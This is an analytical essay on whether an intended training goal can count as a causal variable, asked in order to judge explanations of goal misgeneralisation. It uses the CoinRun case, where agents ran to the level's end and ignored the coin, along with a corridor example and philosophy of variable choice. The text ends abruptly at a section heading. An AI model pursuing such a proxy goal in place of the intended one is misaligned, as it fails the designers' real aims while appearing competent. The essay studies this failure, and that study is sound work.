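# Whether an intended training goal is a variable in a causal model of the environment

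## What is claimed when a proxy is said to be confounded with the intended goal?

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that its designers have tied to certain events. The agent picks its actions according to a rule called a policy, usually a neural network that turns each observation into probabilities for the available actions. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. Training adjusts the policy so that its trajectories collect more reward on average.

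The intended goal is what designers want done when they choose a reward. But a policy can sometimes earn full reward in training by pursuing a proxy, something else that always accompanies the goal in the training environment. If the two later stop occurring together, the policy may skilfully pursue the proxy instead of the goal. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation. One explanation is that the proxy was "confounded" with the goal during training. In the theory of causation, that word has an exact meaning and applies to variables, which are quantities that take values and that something outside the system could set to a value of its choosing. The explanation therefore assumes that the goal is such a variable, which is far from obvious for goals like "get the coin" or "be helpful".

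### The coin at the end of the level

The standard case comes from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a program generates each level. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, it was at a random reachable spot. The agents still ran and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. There was no mistake in the reward. As *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, the agent received reward if and only if it collected the coin.

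"Get the coin", "reach the end" and "finish the level" all described the same training runs. Once the coin has moved, "finish the level" is ambiguous, because it could mean touching the coin, which still ends the episode, or reaching the far wall, where the level always finished. Langosco and colleagues also considered narrower descriptions that fit the training levels equally well, such as "move right" and "move to the wall". *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the "training-compatible goal set" as the reward functions that fit what the trained agent does in the states it visited during training. For CoinRun, that set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

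The definition that Langosco and colleagues give is stated in terms of reward functions. A reward function R takes a state, an action and the next state, and returns a number. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if, in a changed environment, the agent gets little reward because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimise some other function R′. They call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective. "Appearing to optimise" needs some tightening, and they supply it by comparing two explanations of a trajectory τ. On one explanation τ came from an agent pursuing some reward function. Averaged over the candidate functions, each with a prior weight η(R), this gives the trajectory the probability

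p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η(R).

On the other explanation, τ came from a "device", a policy that follows its rule without optimising anything. A similar average over devices gives p_dev(τ). A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces in the test environment. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate R a probability based on what the agent did.

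So under this definition, a goal is a hypothesis about what the behaviour is for. Its probability distribution represents an observer's uncertainty about the agent's objective. No variable in the level has the value "reward for the coin" in one run and "reward for the wall" in the next.

Other definitions make the goal a different kind of thing. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, wanted a definition that applied outside reinforcement learning. They say a model's behaviour is consistent with a goal, in a given setting, if it can be viewed as performing some task well there. Behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once, and the model need not represent any of them internally. Misgeneralisation occurs when the model retains the capabilities for the intended goal in the test setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with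 the intended one. Their intended goals range from collecting apples while avoiding monsters in a small grid world to being "helpful, truthful, and harmless" for the language model InstructGPT. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents on more than a hundred different sequences of tasks. They call the thing an agent must reach, such as a red cross, a "goal object", and they test the agent by putting two objects in a maze and recording which it reaches first. An object, a reward function and a well-performed task are not interchangeable, since the object is the only one of the three that an experimenter can move to another place in the maze.

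### Observing a variable and setting it

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed by an equation from its direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. In a drawing of the model, each variable is a node with an arrow running to it from each of its direct causes. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, not just a summary of the data, and one could disrupt that mechanism while leaving the others as they were.

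An intervention on X, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The usual causes of X then no longer determine it. Observing that X equals x is different, because an observed value still carries information about its causes.

The usual illustration is the barometer, an example that also appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the chance of a storm, while the reading has no effect on the weather. Suppose the pressure is low on 30 per cent of days, the barometer reads "low" on exactly those days, and storms follow on 80 per cent of low-pressure days and 10 per cent of the rest. Someone who observes a low reading should then expect a storm with probability 0.8. If they instead push the needle to "low" by hand, the reading no longer depends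 on the pressure, so they should expect a storm with its overall frequency, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

X and Y are confounded, in this sense, when observing X = x and setting X = x give different distributions for Y. The reason is typically a common cause, such as the air pressure here. Two variables can be correlated without being confounded. This happens when X causes Y and nothing else connects them, because observing X = x and setting X = x then give the same distribution for Y.

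An intervention must also be independent of other causes of the outcome. If the person moving the barometer needle checks the air pressure before deciding where to push it, the reading will still predict storms, and the experiment will show nothing. Nor may the intervention affect the outcome by another route. An inert drug can seem to work, for example, because patients recover from the attention they receive with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two conceptions of which interventions are allowed. In the framework of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind the "do" notation, one may set any variable in the model, with no restriction on when the setting is possible. On a stricter conception, a causal claim about X is true only if an intervention on X is possible, roughly in the sense that someone could describe it coherently and work out what would follow, even if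 no one could physically carry it out. The difference hardly matters for barometers, but it may matter a good deal for goals.

Anyone who says a proxy is confounded with a goal in the causal sense must name two variables and explain what it would mean to set one of them.

### Who speaks of causes, and who of correlations

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, supply most of the causal structure that a claim of confounding needs. They study systems that learn a reward function from human judgements about which of two runs is better. Suppose the true reward depends on a feature z₁ and not on a feature z₂, but the two features are highly correlated in the data. A learner that only fits the data may wrongly treat z₂ as affecting the reward. Chen and colleagues class this as a form of causal confusion, the established term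 for models' reliance on spurious correlations in their training data. Causal terms apply here because the features and the reward are variables, an arrow runs to the reward from z₁ but not from z₂, and we can ask how changing z₂ alone would affect the reward.

They then add that causal confusion can also make agents optimise for incorrect goals, and give the example of CoinRun, where agents confuse "running to the right" with the real goal of "getting the coin". The two things being confused are now things an agent does over the course of a run, rather than features of an observation. They make this change in a single sentence, which is where the assumption about goals comes in.

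Informal writing on AI safety sometimes takes the same step more emphatically, claiming that goal misgeneralisation is a direct consequence of causal confusion. On this view, the learner mistakes a variable W, which only accompanies an outcome, for the true cause X, and is apt to do so when W is easier to learn. W is then called the "confounding variable" and, by extension, the unintended task is called the "confounding task", where a task or goal may be a particular state or a whole behaviour. This terminology is loose. In standard usage the confounder is the common cause, which in the barometer case is the air pressure, but here the term would apply to the barometer. The terminology also treats a behaviour as a variable, without any account of its possible values or what would count as setting it. The view correctly suggests breaking the association between proxy and goal in training, by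 varying the environment or intervening on it. But one would expect the same remedy to help if the two were merely correlated, so its success is no evidence for the causal reading.

Langosco and colleagues describe the proxy as "correlated" with the intended objective, and perfectly so in CoinRun training, which is a weaker claim than confounding. One precondition they list for goal misgeneralisation is that some proxy reward function correlates with the intended one on the training distribution and diverges from it at test time. They come closest to causal language when discussing related work, where they say that certain methods for finding stable predictors might help a model learn "the true cause of the reward it receives". That cause is contact with the coin, an event in the level, and a model could learn this without anyone having treated the goal as a variable. *Superintelligent Agents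 Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise describes going to the end of the level as "strongly correlated" with the intended goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) says that a proxy goal arises when training omits, or rarely includes, the "proxy-distinguishing" situations in which the proxy and the true goal diverge. None of these formulations requires a goal that someone could set, since a correlation requires only two quantities that can be computed from the same runs.

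The most explicit recent causal treatment, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), does not support the causal version of the claim. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with three kinds of node: chance variables for the environment, decisions for the agent, and utilities for the training objective. A shift from training to deployment is an intervention on the environment, and the rival goals are two utility functions, U and Ũ. A training environment is ambiguous between them if, under every training distribution, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. Suppose the environment is ambiguous in this sense, Ũ diverges substantially from U on some other distribution, and the training method may return any policy-maker that is optimal throughout training. The paper proves that the method may then return one that pursues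 Ũ on that other distribution.

Friedl and colleagues use causal models throughout, but the relation between the rival goals is not confounding. They divide the training environment into a descriptive part, which contains only chance variables, and the training objective. Interventions on the environment represent changes of circumstances. The goals are separate from these variables and are two ways of scoring the policies that act in the environment. The ambiguity arises because both goals score the same policies highest.

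### A corridor with a wall and a coin

A constructed example, much simpler than CoinRun, helps distinguish the candidates. An agent walks down a corridor and stops at some cell. In training, the corridor ends in a wall, and the coin lies in the last cell before it.

| Symbol | What it stands for | How it gets its value in training |
|---|---|---|
| L | length of the corridor | 10 or 20, with equal chance |
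| W | position of the wall | W = L |
| C | position of the coin | C = L |
| F | cell where the agent stops | F = W: the agent sees the wall and walks up to it |
| R | reward | 1 if F = C, otherwise 0 |
| G | goal property: the agent stopped at the coin | 1 if F = C, otherwise 0 |
| Q | proxy property: the agent stopped at the wall | 1 if F = W, otherwise 0 |

W and C are layout variables, which the environment fixes when it generates a level. G and Q are trajectory properties, computed from a whole run. R has the same equation as G because the designers, like CoinRun's, specified the reward correctly.

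In training the agent always stops at the wall, so R, G and Q are all 1. They would also agree under any other policy. For example, an agent that stopped at cell 7 would score 0 on all three. G and Q cannot differ in training because W and C are equal in every training level. If the designers then build a corridor of length 20 and put the coin at cell 5, the agent walks past the coin to cell 20. Q is 1, while G and R are 0, which is a simplified version of what happened in CoinRun.

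In this corridor, the coin's position C and the agent's stopping position F are confounded in the strict sense. The length L is a common cause of both, as air pressure is of the barometer reading and the storm. If we observe the coin at cell 10 in training, we can be certain that the agent will stop there. If we instead put the coin there by intervention, do(C = 10), we can expect the agent to stop there only half the time, because the wall is still equally likely to be at 10 or 20 and the agent goes by the wall.

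But the designers wanted the agent to stop at the coin whether it lay at cell 10 or cell 20, so the coin's position was not their goal. G is closer to what they wanted, although it gets its value only at the end of the run, from where the coin lay and where the agent stopped. R has the same values as G and is the reward given to the learner. The rule "1 if F = C" is distinct from the 0 or 1 that it returns in a given run. This rule is closest to what Langosco and Friedl and their colleagues mean by an objective, but it has no row of its own in the table. Which of these is the goal that the proxy is said to be confounded with, and could an intervention set it?

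## What makes a quantity suitable as a variable in a causal model?

Whether an intervention could set a goal depends on what it takes for an intervention to set anything. The theory of structural causal models defines interventions and effects for variables that someone has already chosen. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) says that the theory has no procedure for checking whether those variables were chosen well. Philosophers of science call this the problem of variable choice. Many of their examples come from medicine, where a doctor can measure a quantity precisely and still be unable to say what changing it would do.

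### Total cholesterol

Blood carries cholesterol mainly as low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. Total cholesterol is the sum of the two. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) use a simplified version with invented numbers to ask what would happen if someone set total cholesterol to a particular level. In their example, HDL is high in 20 per cent of people, and LDL is high in 40 per cent, independently of HDL. Total cholesterol counts as medium when one is high and the other is low.

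| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 8% | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor can set a patient's total cholesterol to medium in two ways, called realisations of the intervention. With high HDL and low LDL, the patient's chance of heart disease is 0.1. With low HDL and high LDL, it is 0.8. The population rate is about 0.48, so the same intervention could help the patient or do serious harm. Total cholesterol is a heterogeneous variable with respect to heart disease because its effect depends on the realisation.

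This problem differs from confounding because nothing in the example is a common cause of cholesterol and heart disease, so there is nothing to adjust for. Someone who merely observes medium total cholesterol should expect heart disease with probability 0.61, the average of 0.1 and 0.8 weighted by how often the two combinations occur naturally. That figure would predict the result of an intervention only if the intervention produced the two combinations in the same proportions. Dong writes that some misleading associations go away only when researchers choose different variables.

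A randomised trial would not expose the difficulty either. Randomly assigning patients to a diet removes the influence of common causes, but the patients still get the mix of LDL and HDL which that diet produces. The trial would produce one number, and its results would not show that another diet with the same total cholesterol could have given a very different one. Spirtes and Scheines think it better to report the whole range of possible effects, to state explicit assumptions about how likely each mix is, or to answer "can't tell".

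In a modified version of the example, the chance of heart disease is 0.1 when HDL and LDL are both low, 0.8 when both are high, and 0.3 when either one is high and the other is low. Total cholesterol now has a determinate effect on heart disease, because it makes no difference how the doctor brings the total to medium. It still has no single effect on another illness in the example, "Disease 1", which has probability 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, because a medium total is compatible with either HDL level. The same quantity can therefore be suitable as a cause of one outcome but not of another.

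Poorly chosen variables can also mislead researchers who try to recover causal structure from data. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021) show this with the same example in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*. Suppose HDL causes one disease, LDL causes a second, and researchers record only the two diseases and total cholesterol. The diseases are independent in the population but dependent among people with the same total, because someone at the medium level who has high HDL must have low LDL. Two independent causes of a common effect would produce the same pattern, so standard search algorithms wrongly conclude that the two diseases cause total cholesterol. Casini and colleagues define ill-definedness relative to a set of variables. Total cholesterol causes no such trouble in a model that contains only it and dairy consumption, which they assume raises LDL and doesn't affect HDL.

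### Criteria for a good set of variables

The philosopher James Woodward has proposed seven criteria for choosing variables when the aim is causal explanation. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, lists them, and in slightly different words they are:

1. There is a clear answer to what would happen if someone intervened on the variable.
2. Setting it has unambiguous effects on the other variables of interest.
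3. One can, at least in principle, set it independently of the values of the other variables.
4. The variables satisfy the causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, each variable is statistically independent of everything it does not affect.
5. The causal relationships among them are as close to deterministic as possible.
6. Those relationships are stable when background conditions change.
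7. The resulting graph accurately represents which variables depend causally on which.

Total cholesterol fails the second criterion in the original example. A graph in which it causes both diseases would fail the fourth, because the diseases are independent in the population but dependent among people with the same total. Several criteria are matters of degree, and a variable may do well on one and badly on another. Woodward defends the criteria as means to an end, so someone who only wants to predict heart disease could reasonably ignore most of them.

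It is disputable whether considerations like these constrain the choice of variables enough. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that Woodward's 2003 account of explanation lacks effective constraints on variables. On Franklin-Hall's analysis, the account does not adequately show why an explanation in terms of, say, psychology is sometimes better than one in terms of molecules, because it either gives no grounds for preferring the more abstract explanation or favors too much abstraction. The seven criteria provide some constraints, but they do not include a rule for trading one against another.

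The third criterion is less a matter of degree. A structural causal model has to specify an outcome for every combination of settings of its variables, including combinations that never occur naturally. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) illustrates the problem this creates for logically related variables. Let H₁ be 1 if Martha says "hello" and 0 otherwise, and let H₂ be 1 if she says it loudly. The model then permits an intervention that sets H₁ to 0 and H₂ to 1, which would require Martha to say "hello" loudly without saying "hello". No experiment could determine what follows from this intervention, because it has no meaning.

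Sums cause the same problem. If HDL, LDL and total cholesterol are all variables in one model, the model allows an intervention that sets the total to high while holding both parts at low. Direct effects are also lost, because a variable's direct effect is the effect of changing it while interventions hold all the other variables in the model fixed. As Dong notes, someone who holds one part fixed and changes the total has changed the other part. Researchers sometimes want a sum and its parts in the same diagram. They can mark the link between them as definitional and amend the rules for interventions accordingly, or they can instead keep two models at different levels of detail, which must agree in ways that the theory of causal abstraction specifies.

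Halpern and Hitchcock place the opposite requirement on the values of a single variable, which should exclude one another. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. A model might use one variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. This variable has no value for cases where both rocks hit or neither does, and the model cannot show that the bottle's shattering depended on Suzy's throw. Another variable might record whether Jones dies shortly before his 80th birthday or goes on living. If the model also has a variable for whether Jones was ever born, the first variable has no value when he was not.

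The values a variable needs sometimes depend on what else is in the model. A model of why a stuck door opened only needs to record whether the homeowner gave it a solid push. If the model also includes an alarm that goes off at any push, the variable needs a third value for an ordinary push that leaves the door shut. Halpern and Hitchcock accept that choosing variables is partly subjective and that no set is uniquely correct. But once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations among them correctly describe the effects of interventions.

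### Ideal interventions and well-defined ones

To measure the effect of X on an outcome Y, one would like an ideal intervention. Dong takes three conditions for this from Woodward:

1. The intervention sets X so that X no longer depends on its other causes.
2. It does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. It is statistically independent of every other cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

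The experimenter who checks the air pressure before moving the barometer needle breaks the third condition. Giving patients an inert drug that seems to work because of the attention they receive breaks the second. The effect of X on Y is the difference in Y's distribution when ideal interventions set X to different values.

An ideal intervention need only be conceivable. We can use Newtonian mechanics to calculate how the tides would change if the moon were twice as far away, even if every physically possible way of moving the moon would also affect the tides by some other route. Medicine and the social sciences rarely have theories this exact. Dong suggests that in these fields we have to use knowledge of the underlying mechanisms to tell whether the effect is determinate.

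Even an ideal intervention on total cholesterol would be ambiguous, so Dong introduces a second notion, the well-defined intervention. An intervention on X is well defined for a study of X's effect on Y if the effect is sufficiently determinate under conceivable ideal interventions, and if investigators can, with the resources they have, work out that effect reasonably unambiguously from the intervention actually available, directly or indirectly. The available intervention need not be ideal. One that influences X without cutting it off from its other causes violates the first of Woodward's conditions, but it can still give reliable information about causal structure when researchers use it correctly.

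Dong offers this as a sketch, and words like "sufficiently" and "reasonably" leave room for judgement. The paper usefully separates the ways an effect can fail to be determinate. One is heterogeneity, which can arise from adding up unlike parts or because a variable's effect differs with its surroundings. For example, ecosystems with more species tend to be more stable, but two equally diverse habitats may differ in how their species interact, and so in their stability. Adding species without regard to those interactions may do nothing for stability. But if ecologists compare only habitats with roughly similar interactions, diversity may have a well-defined effect. Probably all high-level variables are somewhat heterogeneous in this way. Dong would keep using such a variable when the heterogeneity is modest, because coarse variables are often easier to measure and cover more cases.

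A variable can also fail because people disagree about what it is. Suppose X consists of facts A, B and C on one plausible account, but only A and B on another. Setting X requires changing C on the first account but not on the second, so if C affects the outcome, the effect of X depends on which account is right. More data about A, B and C will not settle which of them belong to X. In the cholesterol case, by contrast, everyone agrees on what total cholesterol is, and the only difficulty is with its effects.

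Dong's main example is race. On a biological view, an intervention on someone's race would change their genes. But probably no set of gene variants unequivocally identifies a race, so it is unclear which genes to change. If belonging to a race also involves a certain upbringing, the intervention has to change that too. If race is defined by descent, the intervention has to change the person's ancestors. These different interventions may well have different effects on, say, wages.

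One proposed solution, from the philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi in 2013, is to imagine a society with two racial groups whose members are alike in every other possible cause of wages. If one group still earned less, race would be the only candidate cause. Dong replies that in such a society race would be a standalone fact about a person, which it is not in ours. The idealisation therefore replaces race with a well-defined variable that may not be the one anybody wanted to know about. On this view, we should avoid using race as a cause unless someone finds a way to reduce the ambiguity. The argument is persuasive as a warning, but a more specific variable, such as how an employer perceives an applicant's race, might still support clear causal claims.

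Whether an intervention is well defined also depends on which effect the investigators want to estimate, even for the same two variables. Researchers may be able to estimate the total effect of a person's sex on their choice of college major. The direct effect, with the influence of sex biases held fixed, is harder to estimate. Dong doubts that anyone could fully adjust for those biases, because all the available data come from a society where they are always present. So Dong prefers to ask whether we should use X as a cause in a certain kind of study, rather than whether X is a cause.

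### Does obesity shorten life?

Many epidemiological studies have compared the death rates of people with different body mass indices, a measure of weight relative to height, and drawn conclusions about how obesity affects mortality. In 2008 Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman objected that such studies do not specify which interventions on body mass they are comparing. Exercise and dieting could each bring a person to the same body mass index but leave them with different risks of death. If so, the effect of obesity on mortality is not well defined until someone specifies how the obesity is to change. They concluded that research meant to inform policy might do better to study behaviour that people can modify.

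The condition that Hernán and Taubman found missing is called consistency. Roughly, it means that a person who happened to have a given exposure and recovered would also have recovered if an experimenter had given them that exposure. In their statistical framework, consistency is an assumption that can fail. Pearl (2018) replies in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that consistency is a theorem in the structural framework, and that it appears to fail only when people confuse a state, such as being obese, with the means used to bring it about.

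On this view, do(obesity = x) describes a hypothetical minimal intervention that sets obesity to x and leaves everything else as it was, including the processes by which the body responds to obesity. Exercise also affects the heart in ways that don't involve obesity, but those are effects of exercise. The effect of obesity is what remains without these side effects, and it exists whether or not anyone knows how to isolate it. Researchers can likewise study the effect of smoking on cancer even though governments can only restrict advertising. Knowing that effect helps them assess many policies for reducing smoking.

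Pearl also compares obesity to the pressure of a gas. We can change pressure only by changing the volume, temperature or amount of gas, each of which has its own side effects. Yet we readily say that the pressure in a balloon affects its size.

The comparison explains side effects well, but pressure has an advantage that obesity may lack. A given pressure has the same effect on the balloon's wall however it was produced. Other outcomes, such as whether the gas feels hot, depend heavily on whether someone heated the gas or pumped more of it in. Whether obesity is more like pressure or more like total cholesterol depends on facts about the body, which cannot be derived from the definition of do(X = x).

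Pearl leaves some room for this point. He accepts that body mass index is only a coarse proxy and that a proper description of obesity would list many factors. His argument assumes that researchers can model the joint effect of those factors, and his example of a well-specified change is an increase of 1 per cent in the fat content of a certain muscle. That changes one factor, whereas setting total cholesterol leaves the separate levels of HDL and LDL open. If a patient's HDL and LDL are both low, no single minimal intervention sets the total to medium, since raising either one alone would do it. Pearl says that instructions of the form "paint the wall red or blue" yield a range of effects unless one adds further assumptions, and "set total cholesterol to medium" seems to be such an instruction. If body mass index is like this too, his reply does not fully answer Hernán and Taubman's worry.

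Dong gives two reasons why trials of exercise and trials of diet might produce different estimates of obesity's effect on mortality. The effect may be inconsistent, in which case researchers should probably stop treating obesity as a cause. Or the effect may be consistent, and the estimates may differ because exercise and diet also affect mortality in ways that do not involve obesity. Such interventions are called ham-handed, and they violate the second condition for an ideal intervention. Hernán and Taubman's argument does not establish the first explanation. To find out which explanation is correct, researchers would have to study how excess fat tissue leads to disease.

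If the trials disagree only because of side effects, researchers can sometimes correct for them, for example by separately measuring how exercise affects mortality without changing obesity and subtracting that effect. If no such data exist, Dong allows that Hernán and Taubman could still be justified in calling the interventions ill-defined, but that would reflect the limits of the evidence and would not show that obesity is a bad causal variable. Obesity is also easier to monitor across a population than a long list of habits and may explain some health outcomes better, and these advantages can outweigh its defects.

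So on obesity Dong is closer to Pearl. The complaint against Pearl is that he oversimplifies the matter and seems to assume that race can go into a model on the same terms as a biological attribute. A modeller can always write do(race = x), but this leaves open whether the intervention changes genes, upbringing or ancestry. Until that is settled, the model's equation for the outcome has no agreed meaning.

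### Rival sets of variables

More than one set of variables may pass every test so far. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes considers how causal inference changes when one set of variables is replaced with an equivalent set that describes the same system. One of his examples is a pair of particles on a line, each of which stays where it is unless something moves it. The obvious variables are the two positions, P₁ and P₂, which are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

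One could instead describe the particles by their midpoint, M = (P₁ + P₂)/2, and the gap between them, D = P₁ − P₂. Together, M and D determine both positions. The new variables obey equally simple laws, because they also stay the same unless something changes them. They are also statistically independent, since P₁ and P₂ are normal with equal variance.

Now suppose both particles are at 0 and someone moves the first to 2. In terms of positions, this is an intervention on P₁ alone. In terms of M and D, it changes both variables, moving the midpoint from 0 to 1 and the gap from 0 to 2. An intervention on the midpoint alone would have to move both particles by the same amount. Spirtes concludes that, in general, whether an action manipulates a variable depends on which other variables are in the set. We therefore cannot identify the true variables by looking for those that an intervention can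 set separately, because what counts as "separately" depends on the set of variables we have already chosen.

Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends this result to linear structural equation models in general. The title refers to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. It sounds artificial, but someone who grew up with "grue" could find "green" just as odd. A little algebra shows why linear models allow the same kind of exchange. Write the variables as a vector x, their effects on one another as a matrix B and the noise as e, so that x = Bx + e. For any invertible matrix T, the redefined variables y = Tx satisfy

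y = (TBT⁻¹)y + Te,

which is again a set of linear equations with noise. Even if the original noise terms were independent, the new ones may be correlated.

Eberhardt asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, could narrow the choice of variables. If the first particle halved its distance from 0 at each step while the second stayed still, each position would depend only on its own past, but the midpoint and the gap would each depend on the past values of both the midpoint and the gap. That is a good reason to prefer positions, although the other description would also be correct. In the original example, where both particles stay still, the two descriptions are equally simple.

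This does not make causal claims arbitrary, because both descriptions give the same positions for the two particles after any push. They differ only in whether the push counts as a change to one variable or two. But a claim that one quantity causes another, or that an intervention changed only one thing, is incomplete unless it specifies the set of variables.

Scientists often choose between sets of variables for more practical reasons. Rice describes a model of how a wasting disease spreads among mule deer. The modellers divided the landscape into blocks 30 kilometres square because existing measurements came at that scale, and averaged over smaller features so that they could use a technique already familiar from physics. Simulating one year took 3.85 seconds, compared with 45 hours without averaging. Rice calls the pressure to use what is at hand the "tyranny of availability", and argues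 that it constrains nearly all modelling, whatever the modeller's further aims. Such reasons can justify using a variable, but they don't ensure that it has a determinate effect, and Rice warns against concluding that the variables in a successful model are the natural ones. A causal claim that uses such a variable still has to meet criteria like Woodward's.

### Questions for a candidate variable

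For a candidate variable X, an outcome Y and a stated set of other variables, these considerations come down to six questions.

1. Do the values of X exclude one another, and does X have a value in every case the model covers?
2. Could someone set X while holding all the other variables fixed, or does the definition of X rule out some combinations?
3. If there are several ways to give X a certain value, do they all lead to nearly the same distribution for Y?
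4. Do the people who use the concept agree on which more detailed facts make up X?
5. Is there an intervention on X that affects Y only through X and is independent of Y's other causes, or can investigators correct for the ways in which the available one falls short?
6. Would the causal claim survive a change to another, equally good set of variables, and if not, what is the reason for preferring this set?

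## Is a goal a fact about one moment, a whole trajectory or a policy?

Whether a goal can be a variable in a causal model of a run depends on what the goal is a function of. Cholesterol and obesity describe a person at a particular time, and the goal "the door is closed at noon" is similarly about a single moment. But "finish the level" is about a whole run, and "always be able to get back to the start" is about what the agent could have done as well as what it did.

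### Functions of a state, a trajectory or a policy

Write a trajectory as τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T), where s_t is the state at time t and a_t is the action the agent takes there. The simplest goals depend on one state:

g(τ) = 1 if the door is closed in s_t, otherwise 0.

Anyone who knows s_t knows whether the agent achieved this goal. How the door came to be closed makes no difference.

"Finish the level" depends on more than that. If S* is the set of states in which the agent touches the coin, then

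G(τ) = 1 if s_t is in S* for some t ≤ T, otherwise 0.

A state in which the agent is not touching the coin doesn't show whether it touched the coin earlier or will touch it later. Other trajectory goals depend on order. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) uses a small simulated office where the agent must complete several tasks in a fixed sequence, earning 1, 2 and then 10 points. The agent's current position does not show whether it followed the sequence, although a state that also recorded its earlier steps would. So the line between state goals and trajectory goals depends partly on what the modeller includes in a state and how finely the modeller divides time. A chess game could be one time step in a model of a tournament but many steps in a model of the game itself.

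Some goals are not functions of a trajectory at all. Suppose a designer wants an agent's total reward to be predictable as well as high, and so judges a policy π in an environment E by

J(π, E) = mean total reward − λ × variance of total reward.

The mean and variance are taken over all the trajectories that π might produce in E, and λ expresses how much the designer dislikes variance. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes an example. Chance first gives the agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the chances are equal, an agent that always chooses 1 has a mean total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. An agent that chooses the opposite of what it has just received always gets a total of 1, so its variance is zero. The designer should prefer the second agent if λ is greater than 2. The variance is a property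 of the policy in its environment, and a single run may not reveal which policy produced it. Both agents, for example, produce the run "0, then 1" half the time.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of the goal "always be able to return to the start". The agent achieves this goal if, at every time t up to T, some way of acting would lead from s_t back to s₀, even if the agent never goes back. A robot might take the same path through two buildings that look alike, except that in one of them a door locks behind it. The two trajectories are identical, but the robot achieves the goal only in the building where the door stays unlocked. Evaluating the goal therefore requires both the trajectory and the environment's transition function, which gives the probability of each next state. Skalse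 and Abate call such goals modal because they concern what is possible. Evaluating a goal defined by a comparison with what would otherwise have happened also requires the transition function.

In a single known environment, a modal goal reduces to a trajectory goal, because the designer can list the states the agent cannot come back from and require it to stay out of them. A goal about variance does not reduce to a trajectory goal. If one policy always gives a total of 0 and another always gives 2, each has zero variance, but tossing a fair coin to choose between them gives a variance of 1. If variance were an average of scores attached to individual runs, the coin toss would also have zero variance.

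### Random variables, nodes and settable nodes

One could object that any function of a trajectory is already a variable. A policy and an environment together give every trajectory a probability, and a random variable is a function that assigns a value to each outcome. The goal property G ("the agent stopped at the coin") and the proxy property Q ("the agent stopped at the wall") from the corridor example are therefore both random variables, and the mean of each is the probability that it is true.

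The objection is correct, and it is enough to support the claim that the proxy and the goal were correlated in training. But a random variable is not automatically a node in a structural causal model, because a node needs its own mechanism. Even if the goal has one, it may be impossible to set that node while holding the other variables fixed.

The reward R and the goal property G have the same formula, "1 if F = C", where F is the cell where the agent stops and C is the position of the coin. But R comes from a scoring program that compares the two positions and sends a number to the learner, while no mechanism produces G because the formula defines it. A bug could make the program send a 1 when the agent was nowhere near the coin, without moving either of them. If the agent has stopped at cell 20 and the coin is at cell 5, nobody can make it true that the agent stopped at the coin without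 changing one of those positions.

| Quantity | Random variable over runs? | Has a mechanism of its own? | Settable with the rest of the model held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, the coin's position | yes | yes, the program that generates levels | yes |
| R, the reward | yes | yes, the scoring program | yes |
| G, "stopped at the coin" | yes | no, it is true by definition | no, if F and C are in the model |
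| Variance of F across runs | no | no | no |

The variance in the last row is the same whichever run occurs, so it is a constant in the model. A researcher who trained many agents could treat each agent as one draw, which would make the variance a random variable, but the model would then describe a population of agents rather than a level.

A variable can also have a mechanism without being settable, as in Pearl's example of gas pressure. A physical law, not a definition, determines the pressure, yet nobody can change the pressure while holding volume, temperature and amount fixed. This matters only under the stricter conception of interventions, which is not Pearl's.

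### Goals that no step-by-step reward can express

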